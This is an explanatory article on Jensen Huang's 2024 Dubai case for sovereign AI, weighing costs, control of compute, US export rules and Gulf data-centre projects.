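# Jensen Huang's 2024 argument in Dubai that every country needs sovereign AI

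## What did Huang say in Dubai, and what was the setting?

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should produce artificial intelligence using infrastructure, data and models it controls. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips AI runs on. Huang argued for it at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, in a 24-minute conversation with Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He also accused unnamed interests of scaring people about AI and rejected the common advice that every child should learn to program.

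The summit ran from 12 to 14 February and brought together government and business leaders, according to Gulf Business' *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience* (2024). NVIDIA counted more than 4,000 delegates from 150 countries. Al Olama, who interviewed Huang, was also vice president of the organisation behind the event, according to the press release, World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024). The programme entry, World Governments Summit's *A Conversation with the CEO of NVIDIA* (2024), lists a half-hour session in the Plenary Hall at 9.55 a.m., subtitled "Who Will Shape the Future of AI?"

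Huang's day also had a commercial side. His World Governments Summit speaker page, *Jensen Huang* (2024), lists him for a roundtable on "responsible AI" later that morning, alongside ministers from Egypt, Colombia and Mauritania and executives from Microsoft, Amazon and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Moro Hub, which belongs to the digital arm of Dubai's electricity and water authority, announced the same day that it would build a data centre with Nvidia. The Circuit's news report on the session, *Jensen Huang* (2024), called his performance "a strong sales pitch" to the minister.

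Nvidia was by then one of the most valuable companies in the world. Reuters, in a report that BusinessLIVE ran as *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024), put its stock market value at $1.73 trillion and attributed this to its dominance in high-end AI chips. Ars Technica headlined its report on the speech *Nvidia CEO calls for “Sovereign AI” as his firm overtakes Amazon*. Some of Nvidia's sales to the Middle East already depended on US export licences, and Reuters noted that Huang did not discuss the licences in Dubai.

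### The technical terms

These chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first sold them to video game players, because drawing moving pictures requires many small calculations at once. Training an AI model requires the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale, and researchers found that gaming chips did it well. Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models, so it depends on how many chips someone has, how fast they are and how long they can run.

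A large language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and can then produce and interpret language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish them so that anyone with enough compute can run the model and adapt it, for instance to another language. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Huang used the term "open source", which strictly requires more than publishing the weights.

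### The session in order

The fullest text of the conversation is *Full Interview*, a machine transcript that the transcription company Fireflies published with time stamps.

Al Olama began by jokingly asking how many GPUs seven trillion dollars could buy. "Apparently all the GPUs," Huang replied. The figure came from reports about the chip plans of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Daniel (2024) covers in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*. According to The National (2024), there was speculation that OpenAI wanted investors and governments, including the UAE's, to put trillions of dollars into chip manufacturing. Altman spoke to the summit by video link the next day, and Al Olama said he was also looking to raise $7 trillion.

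The minister then asked how governments should plan for compute. Huang answered that the era of general-purpose computing, which he dated from IBM's System/360 of 1964, was over. It was giving way to "accelerated computing", in which specialised chips such as GPUs handle the most demanding calculations. He expected the world's stock of data centres to grow from about $1 trillion to $2 trillion in four or five years. But he said planners should remember that chips improve, and by his account Nvidia had advanced AI computing a millionfold in ten years. Anyone who ignored this, he said, might conclude that AI would need several more planets and suns to power it. The remark seems to be a serious answer to the joke about $7 trillion, though Huang did not mention Altman again.

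Huang did not think the expense would divide the world into countries that can afford GPUs and countries that cannot, because the price of any given level of performance keeps falling. He called the cost of a supercomputer "really negligible" and said that Nvidia had democratised high-performance computing. This led him to argue for sovereign AI. He said every country "needs to own the production of their own intelligence", which meant refining its own data rather than leaving that work to others. Al Olama replied that the UAE completely subscribed to the vision and was already building language models and computing capacity.

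Al Olama then asked Huang to imagine he was president of a developing nation with a small economy and to say which single AI application he would choose. Instead of choosing one, Huang said he would build infrastructure first, as a country that wants food first builds farms. He described the computers as neither very costly nor very hard to install. He would then put the nation's language and culture into its own large language model. Biology, climate science and robotics would follow, since researchers in those fields could use the same computers.

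Al Olama compared regulating AI itself to regulating electricity itself, and asked Huang to name one use that governments should regulate against. Huang again named none. He said governments should extend the existing rules for cars, aircraft and medicine to cover AI. He also spoke of the interests that scare people, and presented open-weight models as the better course. He called Meta's release of Llama 2 the most important event of 2023. Al Olama also spoke in favor of Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, and Huang agreed.

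Asked whether AI would continue to depend on GPUs, Huang said his competitors Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all developing chips, as was nearly every cloud company in China. He argued that Nvidia stood out because its chips were available to everybody, in every cloud and in private data centres, and because programmers could adapt them to each new type of AI model.

The last two questions concerned education. Huang rejected the usual advice to learn programming because people could now instruct computers in ordinary language. He said he would study human biology if he were a student again. He observed that people speak of drug discovery but not of car discovery, and he expected biology to become a field of engineering in which results improve every year.

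Al Olama asked friendly questions throughout. He never asked how a country can own the production of its intelligence while buying the machinery from one American company. That dependence later became the main objection to Huang's argument.

### Where the phrase came from

In the transcript, Huang uses the term "sovereign AI" only once, and he presents it as an existing idea: "there's this idea called sovereign AI". He had some reason to do so. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) traces the concept to about 2020, when European policymakers were debating digital sovereignty and data protection, and credits Huang with making it widely visible from November 2023. The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* describes Huang as "peddling a new idea" from late 2023. The two accounts are compatible if the concept is older than the sales campaign.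 However, Dale's date is for the concept, so it doesn't establish who coined the term.

Huang's earliest well-documented use of the phrase came on 17 November 2023, at the ai-PULSE conference in Paris. He spoke by video from Silicon Valley, and Nvidia quoted him describing "a recognition that every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Scaleway, a French cloud company that had just brought an AI supercomputer with 1,016 Nvidia GPUs into service, hosted the conference. Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* (2023) also quotes Huang as saying that such an AI should reflect a country's own language and culture, so he was already making the cultural part of his argument three months before Dubai. Dale starts from an Nvidia earnings call that same November. VentureBeat also quoted Huang on "sovereign AI clouds", with India, Sweden and Japan as his examples.

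Before Dubai, Huang had spent six months meeting leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, according to Nvidia's report of the session. The company formally launched its sovereign AI initiatives in the same month as the summit, but Lee wrote in *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an explainer from early 2024, that Nvidia had been helping countries build such capabilities since 2019 through a programme called AI Nations. Lee listed projects in France, Italy, India, Japan and Singapore.

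Lee defined sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Dale's definition is stricter, since it requires freedom from dependence on foreign platforms or corporations. A national data centre full of imported Nvidia chips can meet Lee's definition but not Dale's. Much of the later disagreement about whether sovereign AI is achievable stems from speakers using these different definitions.

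Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), judge that Huang and his company became "a primary driver and beneficiary" of the success of the term "sovereign AI". They date its global spread to the period after the Dubai speech and the February launch. This argument rests on timing, and other events in those months may also have contributed, above all the rush of governments to respond to ChatGPT and its competitors. Still, Dale reached much the same view of Huang's role a year earlier.

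### How good the record is

*Full Interview* has the faults of an automatic transcript. Full stops fall in the middle of sentences, the computer scientist Yann LeCun appears as "Jan LeCun", and Amazon's Trainium chip appears as "Tranium". Huang praised a Saudi body for its work on Arabic, which the transcript spells "sadai"; this is almost certainly SDAIA, the Saudi Data and AI Authority. "A smog", in a list of open-weight models, is probably the model Smaug. Only the summit's video can settle such doubtful words. The most important passages are more reliable, because the quotations in the Reuters report match the transcript almost word for word.

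The summit's press release is much less reliable than the transcript, even in its direct quotations. Huang expects the value of data centres to double in the transcript, but in the release it "will multiply several times". In the transcript he praises Core42, an Abu Dhabi company, together with Saudi Aramco and the Saudi authority. The release leaves out the Saudi organisations and has him praising Core42 and "various technology companies in the UAE". Huang told countries that they could not be "terrified" by AI, which the release changed to there being "no room for fear" of it.

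Some of this wording then appeared in news reports. Economy Middle East (2024) repeated the release's statement that each country should have a sovereign system "so that it possesses the data necessary to document its history and future", which is much vaguer than what Huang said about owning and refining data. Gulf News (2024) printed a direct quotation beginning "Data ownership is crucial", which is not in the transcript. It also included remarks about AI factories (Nvidia's name for data centres built to train and run AI) that Huang had made at an Nvidia conference in 2022. Reuters summarised him as calling fears about AI "overblown", a word he did not use.

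Nvidia's own report is closer to the transcript, but the company has since rewritten it. Slashdot's copy from the day of the speech, *Every Country Needs Sovereign AI, Nvidia CEO Says*, confirms that the original title was "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". The wording was Nvidia's, since Huang never said that sentence in the session. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO* still had the original title in December 2025, as did NVIDIA's blog on 23 June 2026. By 22 August 2026, Nvidia had changed it to "Every Country Needs AI". In the text, the statement that Huang "described sovereign AI" now reads "described AI adapted for each country". The rest of that sentence, about a country's ownership of its data, is unchanged.

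NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, online by 6 July 2026, succeeds Lee's explainer and repeats much of her text without the word "sovereign". Her opening line about nations that "control their own data" now refers to nations that "protect and use their data". But the new page still recommends what amounts to sovereign AI, with locally owned AI factories and models subject only to local laws.

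Nvidia did not explain the change on either page, and the reason remains unknown. The company seems unlikely to have wanted to retire the idea, because in October 2026 it published *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026). As Huang toured Europe that month, Basu (2026) wrote in *I am giving you money!* that sovereign AI was "at the heart of Huang's global strategy".

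## Does every country need its own AI infrastructure?

Huang never set out his case in order. Put together from his answers in *Full Interview*, it has five steps:

1. AI begins a new industrial revolution, whose product is intelligence.
2. A country's data hold its language, culture and history. The data, he said, "codifies your culture".
3. A country must therefore refine its data itself: "You cannot allow that to be done by other people."
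4. Infrastructure comes before applications: "Without farms, how can you produce food?"
5. Building it is "not that costly" and "not that hard", because computing for AI improved a million-fold in ten years and anyone can buy the machines off the shelf.

Huang's argument is weak where it moves from controlling data to owning computers. A country may have good reason to control what happens to its data without needing to own the computers that process them. Many countries import much of their food, and they can rent compute too. The case for owning therefore depends on whether a country can afford it, whether its culture would suffer without it, and whether owning gives its government control that renting does not.

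### Can a small country afford it?

Huang answered Al Olama's worry about haves and have-nots by citing the million-fold improvement, but did not break it down. He spoke of "advancing computing and advancing AI", so he was probably multiplying several gains together, such as faster chips, more chips working as one machine, and better methods of training models. Better methods alone could account for much of the total. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve 15 times in ten years, a factor of about 33,000, and hardware would have to supply only a further factor of 30. Nvidia may well have counted differently. But if the total includes gains from joining more chips together, those gains raise costs as well as performance.

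A falling price also helps every buyer equally. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing, a country that spends a thousandth of what the leaders spend still gets a thousandth of their computing. And the leaders keep spending more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and that on this trend single runs will pass a billion dollars by 2027. They conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model". Huang was right that a fixed budget buys more each year, but Al Olama had asked about the gap between countries, which has been growing.

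To estimate the cost, suppose a small country buys 14 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, or 1,008 in all. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of each rack at $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the building, power supply and cooling, according to the Investing.com report *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's figures imply that 14 racks need about 2.4 megawatts. The example uses an electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the top of the range in Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. A staff of twenty at $150,000 each and a four-year life for the machines are assumptions.

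Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $5.45 per GPU-hour in November 2026 for the newest group of GPUs. The group includes several models, but Digital Citizen reported a similar price of $5.50 to $5.80 for the B200, which is closely related to the chips in these racks.

| Item | Arithmetic | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 14 × $3.4m | $47.6m |
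| Building, power supply, cooling | 14 × $2.5m | $35.0m |
| Electricity | 2.4 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 × 4 | $6.7m |
| Staff | 20 × $150,000 × 4 | $12.0m |
| **Owning, total** | | **$101.3m** |
| **Renting, all hours** | 1,008 × 8,760 hours × $5.45 × 4 | **$192.5m** |

Owning costs about half as much as renting if the machines are always busy. A country that rents pays only for the hours it uses, so renting is cheaper if it needs the GPUs less than about 53% of the time. A country with few AI researchers could easily fall below that. Including interest and repairs, which the example leaves out, would also favour renting. But some buyers may pay less than Bernstein's prices. 10fconsortium's *Sorting for Sovereignty* reports that the French company Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install nearly 14,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $59,000 per chip, compared with $82,000 in the example,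 though the loan may not have covered the full cost.

Whether owning or renting GPUs is cheaper depends heavily on the rental market. Tunguz (2026) reports that the B200's rental price on one marketplace rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour over six weeks in spring 2026. Owning in the example costs about $2.87 per GPU-hour, so renting was cheaper in early March but much more expensive by late April.

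Whether $83 million up front is "not that costly" depends on the country. For one with an economy of $10 billion, it is 0.8% of a year's output. It is tiny compared with what the leaders spend. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35 billion, about 420 times as much. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the typical cost at $44 billion, and Nvidia puts it at $50–60 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of at least this size were due to start up in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. If that continued for four years, the small country's cluster would shrink more than a hundredfold relative to the largest site before its machines wore out.

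Huang called building AI infrastructure "not that hard", and Nvidia now sells complete AI factories, some of which can be running within 90 days, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. But they also report that US export controls caused Kazakhstan long delays in procuring its first supercomputer. Difficulty also depends on local conditions. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 older GPUs with evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the UAE. Immersion cooling, in which the hardware sits in liquid, would cut that by 98%. In Bangladesh the greater difficulty is an unreliable grid, and the country's AI policy calls for buying GPUs centrally without specifying how the grid would carry the load.

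### Does a culture need a home-built model?

Huang told governments "Your country owns the data", which leaves open who within the country owns it. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights over their own data since 1998, against the claims of the federal government. A national model could override such rights just as a foreign one could.

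Some evidence suggests that locally built models handle neglected languages better. Yew and colleagues cite SEA-LION, a family of models developed by the Singaporean government, which outperforms leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. But Singapore built it and speakers in Indonesia can benefit, so this supports regional models more than one per country. The lead may also last only until the next general model appears. Nvidia claims more broadly that models trained at home can better reflect dialects and cultural context. *NVIDIA pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) lists the company's examples, including India's Sarvam platform, which covers 22 official languages. The examples describe what the systems do and how much time they save, but do not compare them with general models.

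None of this settles whether Arabic, the language Huang singled out in Dubai, needs its own models. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so American and Chinese developers have a commercial reason to serve it that they lack for small languages. A fair test would compare the Gulf's models with the best general models of the same date, using questions written by Arabic speakers in several dialects rather than translated from English. Unless the Gulf's models clearly win such a test, the cultural argument for a separate Arabic model is only a plausible hypothesis.

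Governments also sometimes care more about who decides what a model says on national questions than about its accuracy. Yew and colleagues recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The description conflicted with the South Korean government's position and prompted efforts to build Korean models. Improving the model's Korean would not have removed the objection, because Japan does claim the islets. A home-built model clearly gives South Korea more control over such answers, whether or not they are better.

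Either aim, however, usually requires much less than a national data centre. A developer can take an open-weight model and continue training it on local text. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at single-digit millions of dollars per model. At the rental price above, using all 1,008 GPUs for a month would cost a similar amount, about $4.0 million. The country would keep the adapted weights and could run them anywhere. Most countries without the means to build frontier models already work this way, according to a Center for a New American Security index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that sovereign AI does not require a sovereign cloud.

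Renting falls short when data, such as health or police records, are too sensitive to put on a foreign company's machines. *Sovereign AI* (2025) distinguishes keeping data inside the country from having full legal and technical control of the systems that store and process them. Renting from a foreign company's local data centre achieves only the first. Sovereignty is also a continuing task, the paper stresses, because someone has to audit and update a model as it ages, so it requires a permanent team more than a building.

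### Who controls a national data centre?

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide control of AI compute into three levels in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and Aalto University. The levels are how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They examined three American, three Chinese and three European public cloud providers, which rent out computing to any customer. Together, the nine held about 70% of the world market.

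According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of these offered AI chips. The 132 were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training models, while the other nine could only run them. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. When the researchers also required that a domestic company operate the data centres, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, and the vast majority were made in Taiwan.

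These counts understate what countries have. The researchers acknowledge that they left out smaller local providers, and the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that the method records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. For example, in an earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the same team of Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found three cloud regions in the UAE in October 2023 but none of the GPUs they were looking for. Yet Abu Dhabi had already produced its Falcon model, so its developers must have used machines abroad or outside the census. The cluster in the worked example would also be missing from the count if a government ran it.

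The gap between location and ownership is better established, because a separate dataset also shows it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among those intended for AI. Domestic companies operated 11% by value. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value, so the shares are rough. The shares matter because US law can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

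Following Huang's advice fully would change who owns the data centre but leave the country dependent on the chip supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main sovereign AI offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, along with a selection from smaller companies, and found that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". For example, a government that leaves the American clouds for an Nvidia AI factory gains control over its data and operations. But it would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another chipmaker, and the likeliest alternatives, AMD and Intel, are American too. OpenAI's offering gives even less control because customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. The survey is not exhaustive, and it focuses more on what companies offer than on how governments have fared with those products.

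Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil-producing land in the Middle East. Aramco, then American-owned, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation, and they find the same language of partnership in Nvidia's blog posts. They also note that new contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal ownership, but governments that could not scrutinise the companies' operations still had little real authority. By analogy, a ministry that owns an AI factory but relies on the supplier's engineers to run it may control very little.

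They admit the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract something the host country had, whereas Nvidia sells something the country lacks. Oil also stays where it is, while AI can in principle be produced anywhere. That difference weakens the AI buyer's position in one respect, because a state that nationalised its oilfields kept the oil, but one that took over a data centre would need new chips within a few years, probably from the same supplier.

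### Nvidia's interest in the answer

Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion for Nvidia, or 14% of its revenue, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and forecasts put it at $200 billion in the coming years. Deloitte notes that the company had predicted $20 billion for 2025. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of AI factories. They see this partly as a way for Nvidia to find new buyers, since the big American cloud companies are developing their own chips.

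Huang's tour of Europe in October 2026 followed the same strategy. He announced investments in four start-ups in France and five in Britain, unveiled a supercomputer in Sweden, and urged Germany's chancellor to ease regulation. Basu puts Nvidia's investments in Europe at roughly $10 billion and notes that investors worry about how much demand can sustain itself when Nvidia helps finance its own customers.

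Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make Huang's argument false, and a company that sells to dozens of governments may understand their needs better than most. But the interest is a reason to check the steps that a salesman would be tempted to exaggerate. Huang's claims that AI infrastructure is inexpensive and easy to build hold for a small cluster, but not for competing with the leaders in AI. His step from controlling data to buying computers also needs checking, because Nvidia gains sales from it.

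### The best case for Huang

Continuity of supply has become a stronger argument since Huang spoke. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its most advanced models to any foreign person. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned only on 1 July. A country running an open-weight model on its own GPUs would have been unaffected. It would still need US approval to replace the chips eventually, but it would have years to find an alternative. Renting is risky even without government action because GPUs can be scarce, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likened trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

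Having some compute of its own can also give a government bargaining power. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that a deliberately small amount, preferably pooled among several countries, makes a government's rules credible and its dependence reversible. A foreign provider can ignore the rules if the country has no alternative. The argument seems right for cloud and model companies, which the country could then leave. But a small amount of compute gives a country little bargaining power with Nvidia, for whom a buyer of 1,008 GPUs is a very small customer.

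The argument from local skills is more mixed. Meinhardt and colleagues found that sovereign AI projects give some local developers access to GPUs for the first time, and people who run a cluster learn things that people who rent one do not. But much of the training comes from the supplier. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, according to Yew and colleagues, and skills in its tools make it harder for a country to switch suppliers.

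Critics may be setting the bar for sovereignty too high. Hardly any country is fully independent in food or energy, yet governments still keep reserves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes sovereignty as a separate choice for each part of the system, such as chips, data centres and models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier capability secure enough domestic compute to run models for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The $101 million cluster falls within that range, so something like Huang's proposal is a reasonable purchase for many countries. It is harder to justify for a country with unreliable electricity or with neighbours willing to share a cluster. CSET adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

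## How far did sovereign AI shape policy in the Gulf?

When Al Olama told Huang that the UAE completely subscribed to his vision, he was describing a policy more than six years old. The UAE made Al Olama its minister for AI in October 2017 and launched a national AI strategy the same month. In 2019, Saudi Arabia founded SDAIA, the authority that Huang praised on stage for its work on Arabic.

Abu Dhabi also had two well-known language models by the time of the session. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, published the weights of Falcon in May 2023. The city's AI university and a subsidiary of G42 released Jais, a model for Arabic and English, that August. In October G42 merged several of its businesses into Core42, which Huang also praised.

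The UAE developed both models without the kind of national data centre that Huang recommended. The institute trained Falcon on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Jais's developers used a supercomputer in California built by Cerebras, an American competitor of Nvidia. The UAE therefore had its own Arabic model before it owned such a data centre, which weakens Huang's claim that infrastructure has to come first.

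### What Washington allowed

Gulf governments could not follow Huang's advice without US approval, although he spoke in Dubai as if any country could buy AI computers off the shelf. In October 2023 the United States had extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chip exports beyond China to many other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, because it feared that China would otherwise obtain the chips through them. BusinessLIVE noted that Nvidia was working with customers in the Middle East to get licences for products that complied with the new rules.

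In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a stricter framework, the AI diffusion rule. It let close allies buy chips with few restrictions but put the Gulf states in a large middle group, capping the computing power each country could import. It also limited the share of their AI compute that American cloud companies could place in any one of these countries. Huang campaigned against the rule. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he called it "exactly wrong for America" because it would push other countries towards Chinese technology.

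The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf still applied. The administration promised a replacement rule, but an official told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer planned one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

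On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so 35,000 was about 6% of its planned purchase. At about 2.4 kilowatts each, as in the earlier cost example, 35,000 chips need roughly 83 megawatts, less than half of what the first phase of Abu Dhabi's new AI campus is meant to supply.

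On 10 July 2026 the United States eased its export rules for the UAE alone, moving it into a category made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. Saudi Arabia is not in that category. Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in the category outside the multilateral export control regimes.

For AI chips the change is narrower than this suggests. The rule itself, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement unless the buyer and every end user are on an approved list. The list contains:

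- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
- G42 and Core42, whose approval runs only until 6 April 2027.

After that date, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status unless they "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase, which might refer to headquarters, ownership or both. The condition is very hard to reconcile with sovereign AI, because it exempts the UAE's leading AI company from applying if it stops, in some sense, being Emirati.

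The exclusion of state-owned companies also fits awkwardly with Huang's argument. Moro Hub, Nvidia's data centre partner in Dubai, is a public body that owns its own machines, which is close to what he recommended. Under the new rule, it would apparently still need a licence for chips that Amazon's local subsidiary can import without one.

Licence-free access could also be temporary. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule because of reports that sensitive technology had reached China. She also said that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump crypto company, World Liberty Financial. Hancock reports that in November 2026 senior members of Congress from both parties pressed to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Possible additions included the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which as introduced would require exported chips to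 have a way to verify their location. But the executive controls licences, so Congress has limited direct power over them.

### Announced and working capacity

The largest Gulf project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The two countries' presidents unveiled it on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the terms. G42 builds the campus and American companies help to operate it. The compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies). The UAE must also check who the customers are and prevent chips from being diverted.

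In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. When Washington eased the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) recorded that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

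Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is the first phase. G42 is building it with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the cluster will be able to connect every UAE government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. Those models would be mainly American. A US order like the one that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 could therefore affect users in Abu Dhabi, even though the computers are there.

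Only a small part of the campus is close to opening. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was due to open at the end of the year. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, was still expected to start in 2026.

In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Huang told Stratechery that the company hoped to build AI factories and host international companies such as OpenAI. Its plans include a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller programme of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts. It is due to begin in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. The GPU count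 is below the 35,000 that Washington approved, so Humain may not need another licence if the chips are GB300s.

| Project | Announced capacity | Stage in autumn 2026 | US licences for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction; first 200 MW due by the end of the year | Not needed by OpenAI or Oracle, nor by G42 until 6 April 2027 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | Plan under revision | Depends on the user |
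| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | Needed |
| Humain with Nvidia | 84 MW | First deployment due by the end of the year | Needed; up to 35,000 GB300s approved in 2025 |
| Humain's overall target | More than 6 GW | Seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors | Needed |

Qatar started later. Its researchers released an Arabic language model, Fanar, in December 2024. A year later its sovereign wealth fund created an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The $20 billion is planned investment and gives little indication of working capacity. Qatar has no approved list like the UAE's, so its projects also depend on licences for advanced chips.

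### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

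Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably go to several sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported that both countries were pressing ahead and that Humain said its own plans were on schedule. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the first phase continues in all of them and G42 also told Reuters that the details were under continuous review.

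Huang's argument in Dubai left out physical security. He treated computers at home as safer than computers abroad, which is true if the danger is a foreign government cutting off access. But in a war, a country can lose its domestic computers in the same attack as its power stations. American involvement probably added to the danger in the UAE, since Iran was aiming at American-linked sites. A purely national data centre might have been a less attractive target, but it would still have been at risk.

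The war also helped the UAE get chips. The July rule cites the country's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran as one reason for the better treatment, along with decades of military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

### Huang's influence

If Huang's speech shaped Gulf policy, its influence should be visible in what governments did afterwards, the reasons they gave, or his part in their decisions.

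Policy changed mostly in scale after the session, and the timing suggests that US decisions were the cause. The big projects date from May 2025, fifteen months after the Dubai session and in the same week as Trump's visit and the end of the diffusion rule. In April 2024, Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an arrangement that both governments supported. The Moro Hub project is also weak evidence that the speech had influence, because Moro Hub announced it the same day and must have agreed on it with Nvidia earlier.

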